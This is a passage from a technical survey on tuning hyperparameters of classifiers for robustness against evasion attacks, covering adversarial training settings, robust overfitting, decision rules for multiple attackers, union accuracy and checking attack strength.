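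Duesterwald and colleagues describe tuning as a multi-objective problem but report only the best setting under each of several limits, which gives a few points on the Pareto front. That is probably enough for a system with a firm accuracy requirement.

### SVMs and the choice of features

A linear SVM's constant $C$ affects evasion through the ratio of the score to the weight norm, which is $g(x)/\|w\|_2$ under L2. Shrinking the weights doesn't help if the scores shrink in proportion. A smaller $C$ helps when it widens the margin without causing too many errors, and the designer has to measure both the margin and the errors to know whether it does.

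With the RBF kernel, a training example keeps 91% of its influence at a distance of 3 if $\gamma=0.01$ but only 1% if $\gamma=0.5$. The score is therefore close to a constant far from all the training data. If that constant is on the legitimate side of the threshold, the attacker can evade detection by making a file unlike anything in the training set. If it is on the malicious side, the classifier flags such files, along with unusual legitimate ones.

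A large $\gamma$ can stall a gradient attack, so a careless tuning loop may favour it even if the classifier is no more robust. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, reduce this risk by running the search twice, once from the malicious sample and once from the nearest legitimate sample. They keep whichever evading point is closer to the malicious sample.

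In a 2014 study by Biggio and colleagues, the best $\gamma$ for an intrusion detector changed under attack, but that attack was on the training data. Zhang and colleagues studied evasion but chose $C$ and $\gamma$ by accuracy on clean data. Neither study shows which value of $\gamma$ best resists evasion.

What Zhang and colleagues did tune against the attacker was the set of features. Designers often drop features to make a classifier faster, and clean accuracy may hardly change, but the attacker may then need fewer changes to evade it. To choose $m$ features out of $d$, Zhang and colleagues add a security term to the usual objective:

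$$\max_\theta\; G(\theta)+\lambda S(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k=1}^d\theta_k=m.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is 1 if the classifier uses feature $k$ and 0 if not, $G$ is clean accuracy, and $S$ is the average size of the smallest change that gets a malicious sample past the classifier. Forward selection starts with no features. At each step it tries adding each remaining feature, trains and attacks the resulting classifier by cross-validation, and keeps the feature with the best total. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes them one at a time in the same way. Because $S$ is a distance and $G$ is a proportion, the method divides $\lambda$ at each step by the largest $S$ among the options.

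They tried $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose the highest one that reduced the detection rate on unattacked data by at most 1%, measured with 1% of legitimate inputs flagged. In effect, they used a limit on clean performance to choose the weight in a weighted sum.

The spam experiment selected features for a linear SVM from 500 words. Features selected with the security term gave significantly better detection under attack at every subset size shown, from 100 to 400 words, with no significant loss on clean mail. However, an attacker who changed 20 words could still evade the filter almost every time, even with a surrogate trained on only 500 emails.

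The PDF results were less clear. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none, and the classifier was an SVM with an RBF kernel. The security term usually helped, but against a full-knowledge attacker most of the differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because each training set had only 500 files. The method worked mainly by preferring keywords that are more common in malicious files. An attacker who cannot remove keywords cannot lower their counts to look legitimate. A designer could favor such keywords without simulating an attack, but Zhang and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

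Simulating the attacks takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 features out of 500 by forward selection means comparing 45,050 subsets. With five-fold cross-validation, that requires training and attacking 225,250 classifiers, before any tuning of $C$. This is practical for a small linear SVM but not for a large neural network.

### Settings in adversarial training

The two obvious settings that adversarial training adds are the training budget and the share of examples to attack. Duesterwald and colleagues trained networks with 50 combinations of the two, ten times each, on handwritten digits and on SVHN. Raising either setting tended to improve robustness and lower clean accuracy, but past a certain point robustness also fell sharply. They attribute this drop to networks too small to fit such strongly attacked data. The best region differed between the two datasets, and SVHN had several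 separate peaks.

The most robust settings found used a larger budget in training than the attacker had at test time: 0.49 versus 0.3 for digits, and 0.049 versus 0.03 for SVHN. With the limit on clean accuracy in place, the best training budget for digits fell to 0.22. The training budget is therefore a setting to tune, but the test budget comes from the threat model and has to stay fixed during tuning.

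Duesterwald and colleagues also compared three ways to search a grid of 900 combinations. Grid search tries evenly spaced settings, random search picks them at random, and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next. TPE was generally the most efficient, although random search did better in the first few trials. All three came close to their best results after about 50 trials. Under very tight accuracy limits, random search and TPE sometimes found no acceptable setting, so the researchers recommend repeating the search.

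More ordinary settings can matter just as much. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the details of 21 earlier training methods for CIFAR-10. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005 across these methods. In the paper's experiments, a small difference in weight decay could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%, enough to cancel the benefit of a new method. If a designer compares two published methods using their original settings, any difference in robust accuracy may therefore come from the settings rather than the methods.

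Clean validation can be a poor guide to these choices. For a large network called WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1, changed the number of images per training step, and measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD:

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 84.20% | 54.69% |
| 128 | 86.07% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 86.21% | 52.90% |
| 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% |

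Choosing by clean accuracy would mean a batch size of 512, which gains 0.22 points on clean images but loses 6.43 on attacked ones. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size recovered most of that loss, bringing robust accuracy at 512 to 55.49%. The best value of each setting depends on the other, so tuning them one at a time can give the wrong value for both.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, involved a similar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On a smaller network, Adam had higher clean accuracy than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum (83.20% against 82.52%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (44.04% against 48.51%). Pang and colleagues used one fixed starting learning rate for Adam, so the learning rate may explain some of the gap.

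They also found a setting that would mislead a tuning loop that uses too weak an attack. In one version, cutting the training attacks short raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 46.04%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 53.58% to 53.22%, so a loop using that attack would make the change look like an excellent trade under either a weighted sum or a limit on clean loss. The AutoAttack drop is much smaller than the collapse that Brooks and colleagues saw, so it is easier to miss.

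### Separate settings for clean and adversarial training

Many designers train a network on clean images first and switch to adversarial training later, which saves computation. They must decide whether to use the same learning rate, momentum and batch size in both phases. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) investigated this by measuring 19,208 configurations of three networks, trained on ImageNet (a large photograph collection), SVHN and CIFAR-10. This took about 50,000 GPU hours, an average of 2.6 per configuration.

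Sharing settings between the two phases gave 320 combinations. Separate settings gave 2,560, even with only two values each for learning rate, momentum and batch size. On average, the best result from the larger set improved on the best from the smaller one by 9% in clean error, 5% in error under attack, and 6% in the mean of the two. These are relative reductions, so a 5% reduction would take an error rate of 60% to 57%.

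Mendes and colleagues also report reductions of up to 80% in clean error and 43% in error under attack. Those are the largest reductions from a different comparison, in which the first phase could have used any settings, including bad ones, and the second phase either kept or changed them. They show how much retuning can help when the initial settings are poor. For a designer who would tune carefully anyway, the averages of 9% and 5% are the better guide.

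Even the averages may slightly overstate the benefit. The larger set contains every combination in the smaller one, so its best measured result could not be worse, and searching more combinations inflates the best score. Training also lasted only 16 epochs, or passes through the data, and the benefit could differ in longer runs.

Among the ten largest improvements, the better models used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. This makes sense because the network has already learned to classify images by then and, as Mendes and colleagues argue, should need only small adjustments. A designer who can't run the full search could start by trying a lower learning rate in the adversarial phase.

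### Cheap attacks as proxies

Adversarial training takes most of the compute used in tuning, so Mendes and colleagues tested whether training with an attack that needs less compute could predict which settings would work best with 20-step PGD. Across configurations, results with 5 or 10 steps usually correlated above 90% with the 20-step results, and never below 80%. FGSM, which takes as much compute as one PGD step, was less reliable. Its correlation was above 95% on ImageNet but fell as low as 53% elsewhere, especially for error under attack at large budgets. One known cause is that robust accuracy can suddenly collapse during FGSM training.

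On ImageNet, FGSM reduced training time by a median of 54% compared with 20 steps, while 5 steps reduced it by 42% and 10 steps by 28%. Five steps seem like a sensible default because they give most of FGSM's time saving with much less risk.

Even when scores under the low-compute attack and the full attack are highly correlated, the low-compute attack may not identify the best setting. Very poor settings usually score badly under both attacks, which raises the correlation without helping to separate the best few. It is therefore safer to use the low-compute attack to discard poor settings, then retrain the remaining ones with the full attack.

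Mendes and colleagues automated this with taKG, an optimiser that decides before each trial which settings to test and how much to spend on them. They let it vary both the number of epochs and the number of PGD steps. The table shows how much faster this version reached a result as good as each alternative's final one:

| Alternative | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| taKG varying only the number of epochs | 2.1 times | 1.28 times |
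| HyperBand, which drops poor settings after short training | 3.7 times | 1.97 times |
| Bayesian optimisation with full training every time | 5.4 times | 2.45 times |

On CIFAR-10, it matched the epochs-only version in 22 hours instead of 32. The largest speed-ups came on SVHN, which was chosen for its relatively weak correlation between low-compute and high-compute attacks. An imperfect proxy can evidently still save a lot of time if the search also runs the high-compute attack when needed. Varying only the number of PGD steps worked worse than varying only the number of epochs, so low-compute attacks are best combined with shorter training.

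Measuring how evenly a linear classifier's weights are spread is quicker than simulating an attack, but it may not predict how hard the classifier is to evade. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard measure of evenness, which is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when every feature has the same weight. Across 200 linear classifiers, it had almost no correlation with the average number of changes needed for evasion. They suggest this is because the measure ignores the data. For example, a classifier with even weights is still easy to evade if most malicious inputs score only just above the threshold. Spreading the weights did help against Android malware, but the near-zero correlation is a good reason to check any proxy against real attacks on a sample of models before relying on it.

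### When to stop training

The number of epochs is also a hyperparameter, and it matters more than usual in adversarial training. Networks trained on clean images usually keep improving, or at least do no worse, when training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that continued adversarial training can make networks less robust, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, error under attack reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200. It had risen to 51.4% by the end, although error on the attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

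The discovery changed how researchers judged newer training methods. TRADES, which balances clean against robust error, reached its published error of 43.4% under the same CIFAR-10 attack with a network whose training had stopped early. Many had seen this result as a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error was 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best epoch, did as well as TRADES at its best. They also tried stronger regularisation and several ways of altering the training images, but none on its own did better than stopping early.

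They chose their best epochs by test-set performance, so the reported minimum is a little too optimistic. The fluctuation between epochs was small compared with the 8-point rise on CIFAR-10, so the phenomenon is not in doubt. The designer should choose the epoch on attacked validation data, as Brooks and colleagues did. Ten-step adversarial training on 45,000 images needs 450,000 attack gradients per epoch, and checking 1,024 validation images with a 20-step attack adds less than 5% to that.

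Each combination of settings needs its own stopping point. Pang and colleagues found that networks with lower weight decay learned faster but overfitted sooner, so comparing all settings at the same late epoch would exaggerate the advantage of higher weight decay. Higher weight decay kept some advantage even when the learning rate was cut before overfitting began.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that networks become less robust on new images late in training because they rely less on features shared by several classes. Wheels, for example, are shared by cars and trucks. They help the network rule out all the other classes, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. Once the training loss is low, in their view, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on such features. In their main example,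 reliance on shared features rose until the most robust epoch, 108 of 200, and then fell.

The timing fits their explanation that losing shared features causes the decline, but doesn't prove it. Whatever the cause, overfitting in their experiments was worse at larger training budgets, up to the usual 8/255, so changing the budget means looking for the stopping point again. Overfitting was milder when the network learned from another network's graded predictions, which can preserve similarities between classes, instead of from a single correct label per image.

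Newer optimisers have not removed the problem. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, tested Muon, which adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that no direction dominates. They trained a large network, WRN-34-20, on CIFAR-10 images attacked under L1 or L-infinity budgets. Robust accuracy here is the share of images that withstand attacks under L1, L2 and L-infinity:

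| Optimiser | Clean, chosen epoch | Robust, chosen epoch | Clean, last epoch | Robust, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.35% | 36.51% | 82.58% | 33.26% |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 72.39% | 34.65% | 72.39% | 34.63% |
| Muon | 76.41% | 39.15% | 86.51% | 11.10% |

Muon was the best of the three at the chosen epoch and by far the worst at the last, even though its clean accuracy rose by 10 points. A designer tracking only clean validation accuracy would have seen steady progress. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell by only about 2 points, so tracking it would hardly have helped either. Almost all the loss was in accuracy under L1 attacks, which dropped from 47.68% to 11.10%.

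Muon's lead also depends on the task and the tuning. On ImageNet, SGD reached 20.17% robust accuracy and Muon 16.21%. Yan and colleagues think Muon may need more careful learning-rate tuning there, and they are right not to treat this result as a final ranking of the optimisers.

Yan and colleagues chose the epoch by robustness to L-infinity attacks on a small validation subset, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. For one image transformer trained with the SAM optimiser, the last epoch was slightly more robust than the "best" one. The choice of attack could matter much more. When they trained the smaller WRN-34-10 with SGD against L1 attacks only, the epoch chosen by L-infinity robustness had 33.27% accuracy under L1 attacks, almost 18 points below the last epoch's 51.04%. The designer should pick the epoch using the attack that the model is meant to resist. If there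 are several such attacks, the designer must decide before training starts how to weigh them.

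## Choosing when different attackers favour different settings

A setting that protects a model against one attacker can expose it to another. Zimmer and Karame found that, in ordinary training on clean images, a low learning rate made classifiers harder to fool with transfer attacks but easier to fool with query attacks. A designer who expects both kinds of attack has to decide how much weight to give each.

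### Two attackers and four hyperparameters

For their main experiments, Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. They started from common default settings and varied one hyperparameter at a time:

| Hyperparameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.4 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Momentum, the share of past updates carried into the next | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.99 |
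| Batch size | 128 | 32 to 2,048 |

Both attackers had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The transfer attacker used ten surrogates trained with default settings, and the query attacker ran Square Attack with 500 queries per image. Each attack used 1,000 test images, and the results are averages over three training runs. For a single model, three of the 15 learning rates show the pattern:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
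|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.0008 | 87% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |

Lower weight decay and larger batches also helped against transfer attacks. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41% with a weight decay of 0.000004, and to 27% with a batch size of 2,048. Momentum had little effect for a single model.

The results for query attacks are noisier. The default model appears in all four series of experiments, and its accuracy under the query attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the drop to 15% at a very low learning rate is probably real.

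On ImageNet, Zimmer and Karame varied only the learning rate and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21%, but reduced accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 23% and clean accuracy from 69% to 56%.

### Why smoothness matters to both attackers

Their explanation is that the learning rate affects how smooth the model is. Suppose that the training loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12a\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a parameter's distance from the minimum and $a$ is the curvature. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

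$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta a)\,\theta,$$

which is closer to the minimum only if $a<2/\eta$. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore can't settle where the curvature exceeds 20, whereas 0.0002 can settle at curvatures up to 10,000. Training with momentum and small batches follows this rule only roughly, but high learning rates do tend to lead to flatter minima.

Models at flatter minima also tend to respond more smoothly to changes in the input. Zimmer and Karame tested this on 100 images and found that lower learning rates increased the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. The median cosine similarity between the target's gradients and those of a surrogate trained at the default rate also fell from about 0.25 to nearly 0, so a change that fooled the surrogate had less effect on the target.

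They also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack transfers, but it supports their claim less well. The target model contributes this term:

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\sigma\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $\ell_{\min}$ is its lowest loss on any wrong label, $B$ is a cap on its gradient, $S$ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, and $\sigma$ is the target's curvature. Raising $\sigma$ alone shrinks the denominator, which raises the limit. A rougher target lowers the limit only if $S$ falls enough to compensate, so the explanation depends on the measured drop in gradient similarity.

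For query attacks, they cite a lower limit on the size of a successful change $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|\ge\frac{c}{\|g\|}-2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise. With $c=0.1$ and $\|g\|=1$, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.08 if the curvature is 1, but the guarantee drops to 0.02 if the curvature is 4. This limit concerns the size of the change, not the number of queries needed to find it, so it only partly explains why Square Attack did better against rougher models.

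Demontis and colleagues give almost the opposite advice in their study of transfer attacks. They recommend smoother, strongly regularised models, because these withstood full-knowledge attacks better than weakly regularised versions of the same algorithms on both handwritten digits and Android malware. Their formula for a transfer attack's effect helps to explain the disagreement. It multiplies the size of the target's gradient by the cosine between the target's and surrogate's gradients. If a rougher target has a gradient three times as large but a quarter of the cosine, the attack is three quarters as effective. If the cosine only halves, the attack is one and a half times as effective. Roughness can therefore weaken or strengthen a transfer attack, so a designer should measure its effect on the candidate models.

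### Four decision rules

Let $A_a(h)$ be the accuracy of setting $h$ under attack $a$, and $A_a^*$ the best accuracy that any candidate reaches under that attack. Three rules each select a setting:

- **Worst case:** choose the $h$ with the largest $\min_a A_a(h)$.
- **Weighted average:** choose the $h$ with the largest $\sum_a p_aA_a(h)$, where $p_a$ is the expected share of attacks of type $a$.
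- **Smallest regret:** choose the $h$ with the smallest $\max_a\,[A_a^*-A_a(h)]$, the most that the choice can lose compared with the best candidate for the attack that actually comes.

The Pareto front, used earlier to compare clean and robust accuracy, instead keeps several settings for the designer to choose from. Applied to all the learning rates that Zimmer and Karame tested on a single model, the rules give:

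| Rule | What it needs besides the scores | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Nothing | 0.0008 | 0.002 |
| Weighted average, half of each attack | The share of each attack | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| Smallest regret | A good reference score for each attack | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
| Pareto front, two attacks | A later decision | 5 of 15 settings | 4 of 9 settings |

All of them also need a list of attacks to consider. These results exclude clean accuracy, whose weight depends on how often attacks occur.

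The weighted average changes its choice as the mix of attackers changes. If a share $p$ of attacks are transfer attacks, the three CIFAR-10 settings in the earlier table have these expected accuracies, in percent:

$$49p+15(1-p),\qquad 39p+21(1-p),\qquad 29(1-p).$$

A learning rate of 0.08 is best when $p$ is below about 0.17, 0.0008 is best between about 0.17 and 0.375, and 0.0002 is best above that. A rough estimate of $p$ is often enough, since any value from 0.2 to 0.35 leads to the same choice. The lower boundary is uncertain, though, because learning rates of 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 all scored 26% under the query attack. If the true score for 0.08 is also 26%, the boundary falls to about 0.11.

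A bigger problem with the weighted average is that attackers can respond to the choice. Suppose only 10% of past attacks were transfer attacks. The rule picks 0.08, with an expected accuracy of 26%. If attackers then discover that transfer attacks nearly always work and switch to them, accuracy falls to about zero. Past shares are a safer guide when attackers can't easily change methods, for example because they can't query the model.

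The worst-case rule avoids that problem but can sacrifice a lot of accuracy elsewhere for a small gain in the worst case. On ImageNet, it selects a learning rate of 0.002 over 0.008 because the lower of the two robust accuracies rises from 16% to 21%, even though accuracy falls by 7 points under the query attack and by 8 points on clean data. The rule's choice also depends on how strongly the designer simulates each attack. Allowing far more queries could push every candidate's query accuracy below its transfer accuracy, and transfer attacks would then have no effect on the choice.

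On ImageNet, the smallest-regret rule picks 0.008, which loses at most 5 points against either attacker. The rule's weakness is that adding an irrelevant candidate can change the choice. Suppose the designer adds a CIFAR-10 model with 65% accuracy under the transfer attack and 0% under the query attack. The rule doesn't pick the new model, but it switches from 0.0008 to 0.0002, even though those two settings' scores haven't changed. The reference scores should therefore come from models the designer could really use.

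Using the Pareto front requires no assumptions about the attackers, but it may not narrow the choice much. Adding clean accuracy as a third measure increases the CIFAR-10 front from five settings to eight. A setting can also be on the front because of one lucky score, which may be why 0.08 is there.

Choosing between models at random can sometimes give better worst-case performance than any single model, as in the alarm example from Cárdenas and Baras. Using the 0.0008 model for 62% of inputs and the 0.08 model for the rest gives an expected accuracy of about 24% under either attack, compared with a worst case of 21% for the 0.0008 model alone. This assumes that the transfer attacker gets one attempt per image. An attacker who can resubmit an image could keep trying until the weaker model classifies it. The query attack may also work differently when two models answer its 500 queries.

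### Searching all four hyperparameters

Varying one hyperparameter at a time makes the conflict look worse than it is. With a batch size of 2,048 and the default learning rate, accuracy was 91% on clean data, 27% under the transfer attack and 28% under the query attack. With a learning rate of 0.002 and the default batch size, clean accuracy was the same, but accuracy fell to 15% under the transfer attack and 20% under the query attack.

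Zimmer and Karame therefore searched all four hyperparameters together with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that combines and randomly alters the best settings found so far while keeping a varied set on the Pareto front. They ran five generations of 20 settings with two objectives, clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. This applied the worst-case rule to the attackers and left the trade-off with clean accuracy open. They then chose the most robust results whose clean accuracy was at most 5 points below the single-model baseline's.

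They also searched settings for ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. In the table, the figures for JPEG compression and adversarial training follow from the differences they report:

| Defence | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, average over the one-at-a-time tests | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| Single model, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Single model with JPEG compression of inputs | 85% | 35% | 30% |
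| Seven tuned models, each trained on all the data | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five tuned models, each trained on a separate random part | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The tuned single model matches or beats all three settings from the learning-rate example under both attacks, with the same clean accuracy as the model trained at a learning rate of 0.0008. Its own learning rate was 0.129, slightly above the default. Its protection against transfer attacks apparently came from a very low weight decay and a batch size of 1,024, so the paper doesn't support a general rule of using a low learning rate. The scores may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the same search that selected the winning models.

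Adversarial training was even more robust than the tuned single model, by 18 points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack, with a loss of one point of clean accuracy. It is therefore the more robust choice whatever the mix of the two attackers. The argument for tuning is that it takes less compute. The recommended settings needed 41 epochs of training on average instead of 186, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model. But a fair comparison should also count the search, which trained 100 configurations for each kind of system.

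Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, credited separately tuned hyperparameters with a gain of about 35 points against transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. Varying the architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule made no significant difference. They found no significant gain from separate tuning on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. However, the tuned models also trained on separate parts of the data, while the ordinary ensembles used all of it. The later study suggests that this difference matters a great deal. With the same default hyperparameters, seven models trained on separate parts had 63% accuracy under the transfer attack, while seven trained on all the data had 0%. Splitting the data lowered clean accuracy by 10 points.

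### What these results say about full knowledge

Zimmer and Karame didn't run a full-knowledge attack on their tuned models, so the paper doesn't show how well the models would resist one. But a full-knowledge attacker can always use the query attack, so the tuned single model's accuracy under full knowledge is at most about 30%.

The true figure is probably much lower, because a full-knowledge attacker follows the target's own gradient, so a poor match with the surrogates offers no protection. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used a full-knowledge attack to reduce an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.7% to 0.0%, with half the budget that Zimmer and Karame allowed. The models differ, so this is not proof, but such tuning is best seen as protection for a model whose parameters attackers can't obtain.

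### Several kinds of change at once

The same conflict arises when one attacker can change inputs in different ways, for example under either an L-infinity or an L1 budget. The strictest measure is union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under every attack on the list. For two attacks with accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$ on the same inputs,

$$\max(0,\;A_1+A_2-1)\;\le\;A_{\text{union}}\;\le\;\min(A_1,A_2).$$

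The worst-case rule above compares only the minimum on the right, which suits an attacker who must pick one method for all inputs. An attacker who can choose a method for each input may do better. The tuned single model has accuracies of 51% and 30%, so its union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

Tramèr and Boneh use a simple two-class problem to prove that some conflicts are unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p_0$, and each of many weak features has mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature to look like the other class. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature.

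An input from class $+1$ after the L-infinity attack has the same distribution as one from class $-1$ after the L1 attack. In both, the strong feature is $+1$ with probability $p_0$ and the weak features have mean $-\eta$. Whichever label a classifier gives such an input is therefore wrong for one of the classes. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than ignoring the input. Real images are more complicated than this example, but the proof shows that more data or a better algorithm can't always remove the conflict.

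They then tried two training methods that correspond to two of the decision rules. The "avg" method trains on the attacked versions from all attacks, and the "max" method trains only on whichever version has the highest loss. These are their CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity and L1 attacks:

| Training | Union accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| L1 attacks only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
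| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Best possible if one model matched both specialists | 66.2% | 68.6% |

Training on both attacks recovered most of the loss, and whether it used "avg" or "max" mattered much less. When rotations and shifts replaced L1 attacks, "max" had higher union accuracy and "avg" had higher average accuracy, but the differences were under one percentage point on 1,000 images.

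Later work has improved on these methods, though the figures aren't comparable across different budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the worst direction across the distance measures at every step of the attack, instead of running separate attacks and comparing the results. It reports a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 for L1, L2 and L-infinity, up from 40.6% for earlier methods. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each input to specialised parts of a network, reaches 18.23% on the harder CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the best earlier method tested on each dataset.

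Training against a second type of attack can make a model much more robust overall with only a small loss of accuracy under the first. In SGD experiments by Yan and colleagues, a small network trained only against L-infinity attacks had 45.81% accuracy under those attacks but a union accuracy of 8.05%, because it performed poorly under L1 attacks. Training against both lowered the L-infinity figure to 40.84% and raised the union accuracy to 40.37%. A designer who compared only L-infinity accuracy would choose the first network, which has almost no resistance to L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) found a similar problem in ten published models. Compared with their scores under L-infinity alone, their average scores over several distance measures were 12.3 points lower, and their scores on the worst measure were 23.5 points lower.

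A paper's "union" score may not be union accuracy, so its definition is worth checking. *Generalist++* (2025) lists a union score of 55.67% for a network with 46.24% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 65.09% under L2 attacks, but this score is the average of the two. As *S2O* (2026) points out, union accuracy can't exceed the lowest individual accuracy, so the true figure is at most 46.24%.

### When the list of attacks grows

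Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each. To compare easy and hard attacks fairly, they divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a reference model trained specifically against it:

$$\text{competitiveness ratio}=100\times\frac{A_a(h)}{A_a^*}.$$

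The ratio is a relative form of regret, and a ratio of 100 means the model does as well as the specialist. The best average ratio over the 180 attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. The top three models by worst-case ratio ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio.

The worst-case winner is hard to recommend. Its clean accuracy was 72.47%, compared with 88.87% for the model with the best average, and its worst-case score was 3.30, against 3.04 for the next model. Every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack, so the worst-case ranking mostly compares failures. The average has a different weakness, which is that it counts all 180 attacks equally. A designer who expects few elastic distortions should give them less weight, or leave out attack strengths that real attackers are unlikely to use.

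The choice of rule also affects when to stop training. Dai and colleagues found that longer training generally raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, because the model became less competitive against elastic distortions. Extra synthetic training images raised the average ratio and left the worst-case ratio about the same.

Even a long list of simulated attacks can miss an attacker who combines methods. Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget between a small rotation and shift and L-infinity noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 56.0%, from 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one or the other for each image. On handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes made less difference, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. They prove that such a mixture never beats the better of the two pure attacks on a linear classifier, but the proof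 doesn't cover rotations, which move pixels instead of adding to them. If attackers can combine two kinds of change, the designer should simulate the combination as a separate attack.

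## Checking that the simulated attack is strong enough

A simulated attack that finds an altered input the classifier mislabels proves that evasion is possible. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the input may be safe or the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the attacker's budget.

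Call the remaining inputs vulnerable. If true robust accuracy is $R$ and the attack finds a share $s$ of the vulnerable inputs, the measured value is

$$\hat R=1-s(1-R)=R+(1-s)(1-R).$$

If $s$ were the same for every candidate, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be right. In practice $s$ varies, and choosing the highest score favours candidates on which the attack works badly:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
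|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 45% | 30% |
| Vulnerable inputs | 55% | 70% |
| Share of them that the attack finds | 95% | 50% |
| Measured robust accuracy | 48% | 65% |

The designer picks B and loses 15 points of real robustness. The designer would rank the two correctly only if the attack found about three quarters of B's vulnerable inputs.

The risk of choosing a model that only appears robust grows with the number of candidates. A loop that tries hundreds of settings will pick out any that happen to defeat the simulated attack, even if the resulting models fail against stronger ones. In an extreme case from the study by Brooks and colleagues, a network scored 49% under APGD-CE but 0.13% under AutoAttack.

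### The PDF malware experiment of 2013

Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2013 study of PDF malware detectors. They took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a malware collection, and 500 benign files from the web. They averaged results over five random splits, each with 500 files for training and 500 for testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100.

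The candidates were linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel and neural networks with one hidden layer, each with several hyperparameter values. Each candidate was set to a false positive rate of 0.5% and scored by the share of malware it missed as the attacker added from 0 to 50 keywords. The full-knowledge attacker used the detector's gradient. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a surrogate on only 100 files, labelled with the detector's outputs.

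Plain gradient descent evaded the linear SVMs after a few additions and needed more to evade the RBF SVMs. The neural networks looked much more robust than either, so a designer who relied on this attack alone would have chosen one. The attacker with limited knowledge did only slightly worse than the one with full knowledge.

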